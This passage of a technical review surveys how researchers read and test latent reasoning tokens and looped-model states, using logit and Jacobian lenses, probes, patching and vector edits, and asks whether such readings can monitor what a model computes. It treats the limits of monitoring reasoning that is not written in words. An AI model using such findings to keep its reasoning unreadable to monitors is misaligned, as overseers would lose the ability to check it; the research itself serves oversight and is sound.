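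As a control, Aswal and colleagues trained GPT-2 in the same stages as Coconut but with pause tokens, which feed no hidden state back. The lens found intermediate results at these positions even more often than in CODI. A readable 40 therefore shows that the model had worked out 40 by that position, but not that feeding vectors back made this possible. In all their models, the order of the positions also matched the order of the written steps much less closely in later steps.

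*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* averages neighbouring latent tokens that roughly correspond to one written step, applies the output layer to the average, and measures how much probability goes to the words of that step. The paper concludes that latent vectors are faithful, compressed versions of the written reasoning. A good match shows that the two share content, but "faithful" is too strong given the results with pause tokens.

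### Finding a solution without an answer key

Backtracking needs a gold trace, which makes it useless for monitoring a model on new problems. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore developed a second method, *forward chaining*, which builds a trace from the vectors and then tests it:

1. At each latent position, take the highest-ranked whole number as the result of a step.
2. List all equations with two or three operands that produce this result. The operands can come from the question, from results already found, or from the top-ranked numbers at an earlier latent position.
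3. Test an equation by changing one of its numbers in the question and running the model again. The number at that latent position should change to the new result.
4. Repeat the test with other changes, up to three in all. If the equation fails, try the next one.
5. Start from the equation that gives the model's final answer and work backwards, linking each operand to the step that produced it.

In one example, Ali has won 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and there are 10 times as many medals in total as the two have together. The third latent vector of CODI on Llama showed 17. Both 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10 produce 17 from numbers in the question, but only 22 − 5 makes sense, as the number of medals Izzy has.

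| Change to the question | Result if the step is 5 + 22 − 10 | Result if the step is 22 − 5 | Number the lens showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 22 becomes 21 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 7 | 17 | 17 |

Changing Ali's medals can't distinguish the two equations, but the other changes clearly favour 22 − 5. The method then found 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390, which completes the correct solution.

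This procedure relies on a finding by Cywiński and colleagues that a given latent position does the same step in problems with the same structure. A correct equation can fail a test if the model rearranges its steps after a small change or miscalculates the new result. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore report results for different levels of strictness. For Coconut on GPT-2, they found and verified a full trace in 93 per cent of correct answers when every step had to pass at least one of three tests, 84 per cent when every step had to pass at least two, and 67 per cent when every step had to pass all three.

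The 67 per cent figure is the most convincing of these. A wrong equation can easily pass one test, as 5 + 22 − 10 did in the medals problem when 22 became 23. The strictest rule, however, rejects some correct traces. It would reject the one for Ali's medals because the last step passed only two of its tests.

The method verified a trace up to 62 percentage points less often for wrong answers than for correct ones. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps in these cases and is more likely to miscalculate as a result. They also suggest that users could treat a missing trace as a sign that the answer may be wrong. But the tests themselves could cause some of this difference. A model that fails on a problem will often fail on slightly altered versions too, and then the numbers won't change as predicted, even if the model was following a definite series of steps.

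Unlike the backtracking search, forward chaining checks whether the reading changes correctly when a number is changed. When 5 becomes 6 and the reading drops from 17 to 16, the vector must depend on that number, and a chance match would rarely change this way. The model may still compute 17 at this position and get its answer by another route. Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not claim that the model uses the traces they found.

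### When forward chaining works

The researchers could use only 460 of the 1,319 test problems. All numbers in the question and the solution had to be different, so that they knew which one to change, and each had to be a single vocabulary item. The method also needs problems that break down into definite steps with a small set of known operators, because it tries every combination. At least one number behind each step has to come from the question, because a step that uses only general knowledge, such as the number of days in a week, leaves nothing in the question to change.

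Many kinds of reasoning don't meet these conditions. In logic puzzles, for example, the result of a step may be only "true" or "false", and several steps can have the same result. The method then couldn't be used to determine which step a token represents.

The share of verified traces also depends on the base model, especially for Coconut. Switching from GPT-2 to the larger Llama reduced the share by up to 49 points for Coconut and changed it by at most 8 points for CODI. Replacing latent tokens with average tokens harmed arithmetic least in Coconut on Llama. That model may do most of its arithmetic while processing the question, which would leave less to read in its latent tokens. The drop for Coconut suggests that larger models may be harder to read this way, but a comparison of two base models can't show whether size is the reason.

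### How many steps can the tokens hold?

The backtracking search found traces less often for problems with more steps. In Coconut on GPT-2, it found a trace for 99 per cent of correctly answered two-step problems, but for only 38 per cent of those with five steps. In CODI on GPT-2, the corresponding shares were 85 and 20 per cent. In both cases, the search allowed numbers from the question as operands.

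Some decline is unavoidable because a five-step solution has four intermediate results to find, compared with one in a two-step solution. But if the search found each result independently in 85 per cent of cases, it would still find all four about half the time ($0.85^4 \approx 0.52$). Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute the decline to the models' limited capacity for long chains. Coconut's training may also contribute, because its final stage on GPT-2 removes any steps after the third all at once.

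School problems vary in too many ways to settle this. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, instead trained small CODI models, by default with three layers, on a task in which every step needs the result of the previous one:

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

The x values are the inputs, and "mod 50" means the remainder after dividing by 50. With inputs 6, 9 and 4, the first state is 6. The second is 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves a remainder of 5, and the third is 5 × 4 + 1 = 21, the answer. Liang and Pan call this a two-hop problem. Each problem has only one correct sequence of states, so a reading can't fail because the model used a different solution.

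In two-hop problems, the second state (5 in the example) was readable at all six latent positions. The logit lens gave it an average probability of 0.36 to 0.71, depending on the position, and a linear probe identified it with near certainty. The last input, 4, was not readable at any of them. The model took it directly from the question when it was about to answer and combined it with the stored state.

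Liang and Pan confirmed this division of work with patching. They changed the second input, which led the model to a wrong answer, and then copied in hidden states from the original run. Copying the state at the opening marker, after the second layer, restored every answer. Copying it at the first latent token restored about 80 per cent and at the second about 70 per cent in the earlier layers, but copying it at later tokens restored none. The lens could still read the correct number at those later positions, even though changing it there had no effect. The later tokens may hold spare copies, since the model can get the same number from the earlier ones.

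With three hops, both intermediate states were readable. With four or more hops, usually only the last one or two were readable, even in problems with 31 hops. Varying the number of latent tokens from 1 to 20 or the number of layers from 2 to 7 did not change this pattern.

### Why the early steps disappear

Liang and Pan looked for the reason in the arithmetic. When the multiplier shares a factor with 50, different states lead to the same result. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible outcomes, so the model needs to know just the remainder of the previous state after division by 5. In general, if d is the largest common factor of the multiplier x and the modulus m, every possible result comes from exactly d different states:

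$$d = \gcd(x, m)$$

The inputs range from 1 to 49, and 29 of them share a factor with 50, so more than half the steps lose some information about earlier ones. The model can often reach the right answer with a rough summary of the early steps and an exact calculation of the last few.

A prime modulus such as 41 has no common factor with any smaller input, so every step preserves all the information and the answer depends on the full history. When Liang and Pan used prime moduli, accuracy fell sharply, and even the last intermediate state was no longer readable during latent reasoning. The model had largely failed to learn the task, so the missing reading isn't evidence that it solved the task in some other, unreadable way.

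To check that this result wasn't specific to remainders, they built a second task in which each step applies one of a fixed set of functions to a small number of states. They could choose how many of the functions merged states, meaning that they sent different states to the same one. In short problems, the intermediate states were again readable. In long problems, only the last state was readable if some functions merged states, and no state was readable if none of them did.

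Both tasks are artificial, and the explanation covers what a model would need to remember, not how these models compute the last state while skipping the others. Still, it suggests that a step missing from a trace of latent tokens may be one the model doesn't need to store exactly, rather than one the lens failed to read.

### Readability and written reasoning

Coconut and CODI are trained on written solutions, which may be why their latent tokens read like them. Liang and Pan have direct evidence for this in CODI. When they removed the loss term that matches the student's hidden states to the teacher's, the last intermediate states in 31-hop problems remained readable. When they also stopped training the model to write out the steps, the readable states disappeared. Learning to write the steps therefore seems to make the latent tokens readable more than matching the teacher's hidden states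 does.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe raise the same concern about their own results and warn that the lens may not work on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining. Cywiński and colleagues expect models to be harder to read if they are trained purely by reinforcement learning, without a teacher that writes in words.

Even with written solutions in training, the tokens don't have to look like the steps. *Lapras* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about time series, such as a run of sensor measurements, with six latent tokens. It uses the logit lens to measure how many vocabulary items each token favours:

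$$N_{\text{eff}} = 2^{\bar{H}}$$

$\bar{H}$ is the average entropy of the lens's predictions in bits, and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of equally likely items that would give the same entropy. In the paper's example, $N_{\text{eff}}$ was about 22, and no item reached a probability of 95% until the model began its answer. The paper concludes that the tokens keep several continuations open rather than reproduce a shortened version of the written reasoning.

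This is a single example, and a spread over 22 items could reflect different lines of reasoning, different words for the same observation, or noise from a lens that doesn't suit these vectors. The question is unusually easy to settle in arithmetic because an intermediate result is often one number with one vocabulary item. An observation like "the readings rise slowly and then level off" has no single vocabulary item, so the logit lens could at best return a few related words.

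## Does the model use what was read?

Information is *decodable* from a vector if some method can recover it. A model *uses* the information if changing it would change the output in the way its content implies. Most readings of non-text tokens show that information is decodable, but not whether the model uses it.

A toy calculation shows how the two can come apart. In Carmen's puzzle, the crosswords take 30 minutes and the sudokus take 40. Suppose a model stores the sudoku time twice, in the vector h = (40, 40), and computes its answer as

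$$y = 30 + h_1$$

A probe reads the second number correctly every time. But changing that number to 55 leaves the answer at 70, while changing the first number to 55 gives 85.

Each reading method can succeed even when the model doesn't use the information. A probe can find a property anywhere in the vector, including in directions that have no effect on the model's later layers. The logit lens applies the model's own output matrix, but at a latent position the model feeds the vector back instead of writing a word, and its next step may depend on different features from those that put "40" at the top of the lens's list. A decoder that gives a fluent description may have filled in the content from the question. Aswal and colleagues cite a case in which the Jacobian lens suggested that a model followed a certain strategy, but the corresponding directions did not have the effect that the strategy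 required.

### Predict, replace, compare

A stronger test is to predict how the answer should change if the stored content changes, and then to make that change. For Carmen's puzzle, it could go as follows (the example and its numbers are invented):

1. The lens shows 40 at some latent vector h. If the model uses this number, replacing it with 55 should change the answer from 70 to 30 + 55 = 85.
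2. Take the vector $h_{\text{new}}$ that the same model produced at the same position in a similar problem with 11 sudokus of 5 minutes each.
3. Put $h_{\text{new}}$ in place of h, leave the question unchanged and let the model finish.
4. Repeat this with a random change of the same size, $h_{\text{rand}} = h + \lVert h_{\text{new}} - h \rVert \, u$, where u is a random direction of length 1.
5. Compare how often the two replacements produce the predicted answer:

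$$\text{effect} = P(85 \mid h_{\text{new}}) - P(85 \mid h_{\text{rand}})$$

Suppose that over 100 such problems the first replacement changes 60 answers, 45 of them to the predicted value, and the random one changes 50, only one of them to the predicted value. The difference between 45 and 1 is strong evidence that the content matters, though someone who compared only the totals of 60 and 50 could conclude that it hardly matters.

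The new vector also contains other information about its own problem, such as the number 11, so a second control takes a vector from a problem with different numbers but the same result, for example 4 sudokus of 10 minutes each. The answer should then stay at 70.

Cywiński and colleagues came close to this design when they replaced one intermediate result in CODI. Of the four 2026 studies below, the first three measure how strongly latent tokens influence the output or where that influence lies, and the last describes how the latent vectors change from step to step. None of them changes a single known number and predicts the new answer.

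### The same readings in other models

Aswal and colleagues checked whether readings that look like latent reasoning also appear in models that lack the supposed mechanism. In addition to Coconut, CODI and the pause-token model, they trained a mixed-stage Coconut. The pause-token model feeds no hidden state back. The mixed-stage Coconut does, but it takes 30 per cent of its training steps from stages other than the current one. They also forced latent positions on the base model and on a model that had learned only to write out its reasoning.

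The table gives their results on school arithmetic as percentages. "Readable" is the share of latent positions where the logit lens showed an intermediate result from the written solution. "Removed" is the accuracy with the latent tokens removed.

| Model | GPT-2: readable | Accuracy | Removed | Llama 1B: readable | Accuracy | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.4 | 1.4 | – | 30.7 | 7.7 | – |
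| Written reasoning | 28.2 | 41.9 | – | 27.4 | 53.3 | – |
| Pause tokens | 62.1 | 26.4 | 21.4 | 58.2 | 26.8 | 3.9 |
| Coconut | 45.4 | 35.7 | 7.7 | 72.5 | 33.2 | 12.1 |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 42.1 | 30.8 | 39.1 | 9.0 | 51.7 | 49.4 |
| CODI | 41.5 | 41.8 | 24.8 | 30.2 | 44.6 | 23.5 |

Readability had little relation to accuracy. The base Llama showed intermediate results about as often as CODI but solved far fewer problems. The mixed-stage Llama was the most accurate of the models with latent positions and the least readable. CODI's average on GPT-2 combines positions that differ widely. The lens found a result 70 to 75 per cent of the time at four of CODI's seven positions and almost never at the other three.

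Readability also doesn't predict how removing the latent tokens changes accuracy. On GPT-2, Coconut and its mixed-stage version were about equally readable, but removing the tokens lowered Coconut's accuracy by 28 points and raised the mixed-stage version's by 8. This may be because mixed training keeps including examples with written steps, so the model may write out the solution when it has no latent tokens. Its accuracy without them, 39.1 per cent, is close to the 41.9 per cent for written reasoning.

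The same controls weaken the case that Coconut searches in parallel on ProsQA. After each latent token, the team had the GPT-2 models continue from the word "Every" and compared the probabilities of the categories at the corresponding depth. In Coconut, the most probable category was on a path to the answer in 64 per cent of cases at the start and 93 per cent after four tokens. Hao and colleagues had interpreted this kind of narrowing as a search. But the figure also rose from 65 to 97 per cent in the pause-token model, which feeds nothing back, and it fell from 91 to 71 per cent in the mixed-stage Coconut. The narrowing evidently depends more on the training stages than on the feedback.

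### How strongly the tokens influence the answer

The team measured influence by patching hidden states from an original problem into a run on a partner problem with a different answer. Their score is the share of the original output that this restores:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{patched}}}{D_{\text{partner}}}$$

$D_{\text{partner}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output probabilities on the original problem and on the partner problem. $D_{\text{patched}}$ is the same divergence after copying. A recovery of 1 means copying fully restored the original output. The reported divergences for arithmetic give the following recoveries, in per cent.

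| Copied positions | Coconut, GPT-2 | CODI, GPT-2 | Coconut, Llama | CODI, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole question | 52 | 60 | 49 | 55 |
| Best single latent token | 40 | 23 | 13 | 21 |
| All latent tokens | 69 | 48 | 20 | 29 |

In Coconut on GPT-2, the latent tokens affected the output more than the question did. Copying them moved the output more than two thirds of the way back to the original, even with the partner's question still in place. On ProsQA, however, copying all of Coconut's latent tokens recovered only about 7 per cent, while copying the question recovered 90 per cent.

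**Sensitive directions.** Aswal and colleagues then looked for the part of each latent vector that matters. For every problem, they computed how small changes to the vector would change the loss on the correct answer. They kept the directions that accounted for 95 per cent of this sensitivity, and scaled the vector's component along them:

$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)\, B B^{\top} h$$

The columns of B are the chosen directions. Setting α to 0 removes the component, and values above 1 amplify it. As a control, the researchers did the same with an equal number of random directions. The table shows GPT-2's arithmetic accuracy in per cent.

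| Model | Average number of directions (of 768) | Before | Sensitive directions removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause tokens | 142 | 26.4 | 23.6 | 26.4 |
| Coconut | 127 | 35.7 | 9.2 | 34.6 |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 122 | 30.8 | 9.9 | 28.9 |
| CODI | 36 | 41.8 | 35.7 | 41.6 |

Removing the sensitive sixth of Coconut's directions did nearly as much damage as removing its latent tokens altogether. Removing the same number of random directions is a fair control here because the change is no smaller. Random directions contain on average about 41 per cent of a vector's length ($\sqrt{127/768}$), compared with 37 per cent for the sensitive ones.

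On ProsQA, removing the sensitive directions changed nothing, but amplifying them to 50 times their normal strength changed 17.2 per cent of Coconut's answers, compared with 0.3 per cent for random directions. Aswal and colleagues conclude that use is a matter of degree, and that tokens a model can do without may still influence it. However, this amplification changes the vector by more than its own length, so it shows more about what the tokens could do than about what they normally do. In CODI on the same task, even 100-fold amplification changed hardly any answers.

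These directions affect the answer by construction. Aswal and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment locates the influence but doesn't show what the model stores there.

### Which steps influence which

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* set the vector of one latent token at a time to zero in Coconut and CODI models of three sizes. It then let the model compute the later tokens from there and counted how often the final answer changed.

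On GSM8K, zeroing one token changed 10 to 20 per cent of answers, or more, in several models. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, it mostly changed fewer than 10 per cent. The effect varied between steps and was often largest in the middle ones. In general, Coconut's answers changed more often than CODI's, and smaller models' answers changed more often than larger models' did.

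The researchers tried five other replacements, including average vectors and added noise. For CODI on Llama, the pattern across steps stayed much the same, so it doesn't depend on using zeros. But the count includes every changed answer, whether it went from right to wrong or the reverse. It shows that the model is sensitive to a step, but doesn't test any claim about what the step contains.

To trace influence between steps, they zeroed step t and had the model give its answer at a later step s:

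$$W_{t,s} = \mathbb{E}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{(s)} \,\|\, p^{(s)}_{t \to 0}\big) \Big]$$

Here $p^{(s)}$ is the model's prediction for the correct answer's tokens at step s, and $p^{(s)}_{t \to 0}$ is the same prediction after zeroing step t. For comparison, they split written solutions into at most six steps and intervened on each step's last hidden state.

In written reasoning on GSM8K, at least 60 per cent of the influence was between neighbouring steps, compared with 33 per cent if it were spread evenly over the 15 possible pairs of steps. In latent reasoning, more of the influence skipped steps. Coconut's strongest connections often ran from an early token directly to the last one, while CODI's varied more between base models.

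This result is evidence against reading six latent tokens as six consecutive steps. The contrast with written reasoning is less certain, because the two interventions aren't equivalent. A latent token is an input vector, and every later position can attend to it. In written reasoning, a last-layer hidden state normally affects later positions only through the next word, which makes short-range influence more likely.

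In the same study, two ways of reading the latent steps led to different conclusions. The researchers sampled several answers to yes/no questions from StrategyQA and kept the questions to which a model sometimes answered yes and sometimes no. At each latent step, they recorded the probability of the less likely answer, $\min(p_{\text{yes}}, p_{\text{no}})$.

When they scored the two answers with the model's own output, this number was low from the first step, as if the answer were already fixed. When they used a probe instead, it stayed higher until the last step, when it dropped. The researchers conclude that the hidden states keep the alternative available after the output has started to favour one answer. But a probe that can't tell the two answers apart also gives both a high probability, so the result may reflect the probe's uncertainty rather than the model's. Changing the hidden states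 along the probe's direction and checking whether the answer flips would help settle this.

### Steering answers through latent tokens

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* reports attempts to steer answers by editing latent vectors. The last column gives the change in the log-probability of the target answer, where +1 means the answer became about 2.7 times as likely.

| Change | Answers changed (%) | Change in log-probability |
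|---|---|---|
| Remove all latent vectors | 10.7 | −0.15 |
| Keep only the first | 8.7 | −0.12 |
| Rotate an early vector towards one that supports the answer | 21.5 | +0.85 |
| Move an early vector to make the correct answer more likely | 24.1 | +1.02 |
| Insert the latent vectors from another problem | 2.5 | −0.05 |
| Insert the written reasoning from another problem | 95.0 | −4.51 |

The paper describes early latent vectors as causal hubs. The two edits to an early vector have a larger effect than removing every latent vector. But the paper reports no random edit of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the 21 to 24 per cent comes from disturbing the vector at all. The second edit also follows the gradient of the correct answer's likelihood, so it shows that changing the vector in some direction changes the answer, but gives little evidence of what the vector held before. The removal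 tests give weak support for a hub, since keeping the first vector prevented only 2 points of the 10.7-point loss.

The paper also claims that latent vectors transfer a "reasoning plan" from one problem to another, because 48.3 per cent of the insertions shifted the model towards the other problem's answer. If the alternative is a shift away from that answer, chance would give 50 per cent. Only 2.5 per cent of answers changed, so the more natural conclusion is that the inserted vectors did very little.

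In a second set of experiments, the researchers used five kinds of edit to raise accuracy on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. All 120 reported changes are improvements of 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. The largest gain, from 50.4 to 52.2 per cent for Coconut on Qwen3-8B, amounts to about 24 of GSM8K's 1,319 problems. Random noise would rarely produce so many gains and no losses. However, the paper gives no error bars, and the validation accuracies it lists from tuning the edits on Qwen3-8B are identical to its test results for that model. Even if the gains are real, such small ones would show that the vectors have some influence, but would not confirm the readings that inspired the edits.

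### Movement and collapse

Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, treat the six latent vectors $z_1, \dots, z_6$ as a path and measure how it develops. Their main quantity compares the lengths of successive moves:

$$\lambda(t) = \log \frac{\lVert z_{t+1} - z_t \rVert}{\lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert}$$

If one move has length 10 and the next has length 5, λ is −0.69 and the path is contracting. The researchers ran GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI on all 8,792 GSM8K problems, most of them from the training split. λ was negative for CODI, while for Coconut it had a sharp positive peak in the middle. They conclude that CODI behaves like a stable system that converges and Coconut like an unstable one that expands.

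Six vectors are few for such a conclusion. CODI's successive moves also tended to reverse direction, which fits alternation between two kinds of token at least as well as it fits convergence. The study added noise to the question's embeddings but did not edit any latent vectors. With this noise, the paths diverged more on problems the model got wrong. The paper's discussion links shorter paths in CODI to correct answers, but its appendix reports slightly longer paths for correct answers in both methods. The measurements therefore describe how the vectors move without showing which movements affect the answer.

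Duraipandian and colleagues also cite SIM-CoT's finding that latent tokens can collapse into nearly identical states when developers increase their number. Aswal and colleagues' results on GPT-2 partly fit the idea that such tokens are useless. On ProsQA, removing the tokens made no difference to Coconut or CODI, and repeating the previous token predicted the next one as well as any fitted model did. On arithmetic, the best fitted model did better than repeating the previous token.

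On Llama, however, Coconut's tokens hardly changed from step to step even on arithmetic, and removing them still lowered the score by 21 points. Six tokens that encode nearly the same useful number can help as much as one. This collapse limits how much distinct information the tokens can carry, but researchers still need to intervene on the tokens to find out whether the model uses them.

### Why the studies disagree

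The task explains the largest differences. Removing the latent tokens lowered Coconut's score by 28 points on arithmetic and 0.2 on ProsQA, with the same training method and base model. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* also found larger effects on arithmetic than on everyday questions. Researchers trained a separate model for each task, so differences in training may contribute.

Inserting latent tokens from another problem had a large effect in one study and almost none in another, probably because the studies used different base models. Aswal and colleagues recovered 69 per cent of the original output with Coconut on GPT-2, but only 20 per cent on Llama. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* doesn't name the model used in its insertion test, but its other experiments use larger models. The studies also used different measures, which matters because output probabilities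 can change a lot without changing the answer.

The type of intervention may affect which method appears to depend more on its tokens. On GPT-2, removing the tokens hurt Coconut more than CODI (28 points against 17), as did zeroing single tokens. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced the tokens with average ones, CODI lost more (31.5 against 26.0). An average token keeps the position filled with a fairly typical token, whereas removal also takes away part of the input format the model was trained on. The two teams used different trained models, so the intervention may not be the only cause.

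### Unfamiliar vectors and spare copies

A large effect can be misleading if the model has never processed anything like the edited vector. For example, no model in these studies produces a latent token made of zeros. Extreme amplification can also create unfamiliar vectors. In the mixed-stage Coconut on ProsQA, amplifying random directions tenfold changed every answer, compared with 43.6 per cent for the sensitive directions. At that strength, almost any edit breaks the model, so the damage doesn't show what the token contains.

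Vectors from real runs are safer, but they can still create combinations that never occur in training. For example, a latent token taken from another question is normal on its own but may conflict with the current question. Varying the size of the edit helps, because an effect that appears with small, realistic changes is more convincing than one that requires scaling the edit by a factor of 50.

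Duplicates cause the opposite error. If the model stores 40 at two latent positions, or can recompute it from the question, replacing one copy may change nothing even though the model normally uses it. Patching results for CODI on GPT-2 show signs of this, with the best single token recovering 23 per cent of the output and all the tokens together recovering 48. Networks can also compensate for a missing part through other pathways, so a model that works without its latent tokens may still use them when they are present.

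Replacing every copy at once leaves no duplicates for the model to use, but it makes the result less specific. Copying all six latent tokens transfers everything they contain about the original problem, so researchers can no longer attribute a changed answer to one number. They therefore need both versions of the test.

### What to ask of a published reading

- Does the same reading appear in a base model or a pause-token model? This catches patterns that come from ordinary training or from the task.
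- How often does the method find wrong content that is equally plausible, such as words of similar frequency or the solution to another problem? This catches chance matches.
- Can the decoder give the same description from the question alone? This catches guesses that owe nothing to the vector.
- Did the researchers name the new answer before replacing the content, and how often did the model give it? This catches content that is decodable but unused.
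- What does a random change of the same size do? This catches general damage that looks like a specific effect.
- Did the replacement come from a real run, and does a small edit also work? This catches effects that exist only for vectors the model never produces.
- If the replacement had no effect, did the researchers also change the other positions that might hold a copy? This catches used information that a single edit misses.

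## Do the methods carry over to other designs and larger models?

The most detailed readings of latent reasoning tokens come from very small models. Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded solutions from GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and from a 1-billion-parameter Llama. Most other studies use models with at most 4 billion parameters. The few Coconut experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters mainly tested whether editing the tokens changes the answer. The problems are also short: according to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, solutions in GSM8k-Aug have one to eight steps, each an equation.

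Liang and Pan's experiments with CODI suggest that training on these written solutions may make the tokens readable. A Coconut model, for example, learns to write "30" after "10 × 3 =" before it reasons in vectors, so it already has hidden states that make "30" the most likely output. When training removes the written step, the easiest adjustment may be to keep producing similar states.

A model that learns latent reasoning during pretraining isn't trained to replace written steps with vectors. It could store a partial result in directions that the output matrix ignores, and the logit lens would then return unrelated words. Models that repeat their layers offer a partial test, because they learn to use the repeated layers during pretraining.

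### Models that repeat their layers

Coconut feeds its last hidden state back as the input at the next position. A *looped* model instead sends the hidden states at every position through the same layers several times before it outputs the next word. This doesn't lengthen the sequence, so these states aren't latent reasoning tokens in the strict sense, but reading them poses the same problem.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a 3.5-billion-parameter model of this kind, called Huginn. It has three parts: a prelude P of two layers, a core R of four layers that the model repeats, and a coda C of two layers:

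$$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The prelude turns the text x into vectors e. The core starts from random numbers $s_0$ and updates them r times, using e on every pass. The coda turns the final state into probabilities for the next word. With 32 passes, the text goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores weights for only eight.

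Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn on 800 billion tokens, randomly varying the number of passes around an average of about 32. They needed no special reasoning examples, but the data was largely code and mathematics and presumably included many worked solutions. Huginn therefore isn't a clean test of whether a model can learn latent reasoning without such solutions.

The other main design is Ouro, introduced in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025). Its developers trained versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens. Ouro repeats its entire stack of layers four times and receives the text only at the start. It is also trained to make a usable prediction after every pass, whereas Huginn is trained only on its prediction after the last pass.

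### What lenses show across the passes

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, ran Huginn with 16 passes on arithmetic problems such as 2 × 3 + 1 and told it to give only the answer. They used the logit lens and a *coda lens*, which first sends the hidden state through the model's two coda layers.

The logit lens and the coda lens decoded the same hidden states differently. After the fourth core layer, the logit lens gave words like "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave digits. After the first core layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits, and the coda lens gave words like "answer" and "clarification". A researcher who tried only one lens at one layer could easily have concluded that the model's states were meaningless.

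Lu and colleagues then followed 67 sums that Huginn answered correctly. If the model works out 6 before 7 in the example, 6 should climb the lens's ranking first. Instead, both numbers climbed quickly in the first few passes, with the final result generally ahead. The two swapped places around the sixth pass in most examples, and the researchers did not explain why. They found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning.

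The test gives weak evidence whether its result is positive or negative. The comparison token was the word "the", and in an arithmetic question any digit will probably outrank "the", whether or not the model has computed it. Huginn also answered only 19 per cent of the full set of sums correctly, so the 67 may include many that it recalled or guessed.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, found clearer intermediate results. They fitted the Jacobian lens on 1,000 texts, targeting intermediate states as well as the final output. When they gave Ouro the riddle "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the middle layers gave words like "boots" and "footwear" in the first pass and "Italy" in the second, although the riddle doesn't name the country. For 47 + 38, the state at the end of the second pass showed "eighty", and the full answer settled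 only in the fourth. These are a few selected examples, but they look more like work done in stages than anything Lu and colleagues saw in Huginn.

The lens worked only over short distances. When Wang and Reid targeted Ouro's final output, the lens showed only punctuation for the first three passes. The concepts appeared when they fitted a separate lens for each pass. In Huginn, a lens worked over about two passes, and uneven spacing between lenses made concepts falsely appear to accumulate.

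Their results also suggest that training affects where looped models are readable. At the end of Ouro's third pass, where training requires a usable prediction, the logit lens agreed with the model's final prediction for 92 per cent of tokens. One layer before the end of the fourth pass, agreement was only 71 per cent. In Huginn, the lens's top word matched the model's next word at 15 to 25 per cent of positions throughout the repeated layers. Wang and Reid think this is because the number of passes was random during training, so the output layer had to work with states from many depths. A model trained in neither of these ways might be much harder to read.

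Wang and Reid also tested where a readable concept comes from. For a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" was readable in Huginn from the second or third pass to the last. In a separate test, they replaced the text vectors e partway through with those of a question that differed by one word. The model switched to the new question's answer in all 30 trials, even when the change came after the twelfth of 16 passes. The repeated state therefore works more like a result that the model keeps recalculating from the text than like a stored memory.

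### How much happens in the later passes?

Extra passes through a looped model may add little new to read. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found that the hidden states in three of four looped models, including Huginn, settled into a fixed cycle. From then on, each layer produced nearly the same vector on every pass. The hidden states in the fourth model, Ouro, kept drifting.

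*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) examined eight models with 1 to 3.5 billion parameters. In six of them, the top prediction after the first pass was already final for 76 to 89 per cent of the tokens in the answer. Huginn's predictions settled more gradually, with 33 per cent final after one pass and 90 per cent after eight to eleven. Predictions didn't change noticeably more often on harder mathematics problems. These averages include many easy tokens, such as the second half of a long word, so they could hide a few difficult ones that need every pass.

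Early decisions also weaken the claim in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* that Ouro's latent reasoning agrees with its final output better than written reasoning does. If the first pass usually determines the word, later passes will agree with it almost automatically, so their agreement doesn't show that a reading of those passes explains the answer.

Results for one looped design may not hold for another. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) notes that few studies compare the internal workings of the two families, Huginn's and Ouro's. In the paper's own controlled comparison, Huginn's design beat Ouro's on all ten benchmarks. Developers may therefore favour Huginn's design, even though the logit lens works less well on its intermediate states.

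### Reasoning in invented symbols

*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) describes a different approach, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, which adds 64 new symbols to a model's vocabulary. The model writes a sequence of up to 128 of them before its response. Each symbol is an ordinary vocabulary item with its own row in the embedding matrix, so a developer can log the sequence exactly, but the symbols have no meaning in any human language.

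Training first has to give the model a use for them:

1. Place a string of symbols between a written solution and the answer. The symbols can attend to the solution, but the answer can attend only to the question and the symbols.
2. Remove the written solution. The model generates symbols from the question alone and trains on them together with the correct answer.
3. Repeat both steps until there have been three rounds.
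4. Use reinforcement learning to reward symbol sequences that lead to good responses.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on two mathematics tests. The token counts include the response as well as the reasoning.

| Version | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | Tokens | AIME'25 accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.4 | 1,205 | 23.3 | 3,981 |
| Trained on written reasoning | 92.6 | 1,671 | 25.6 | 9,343 |
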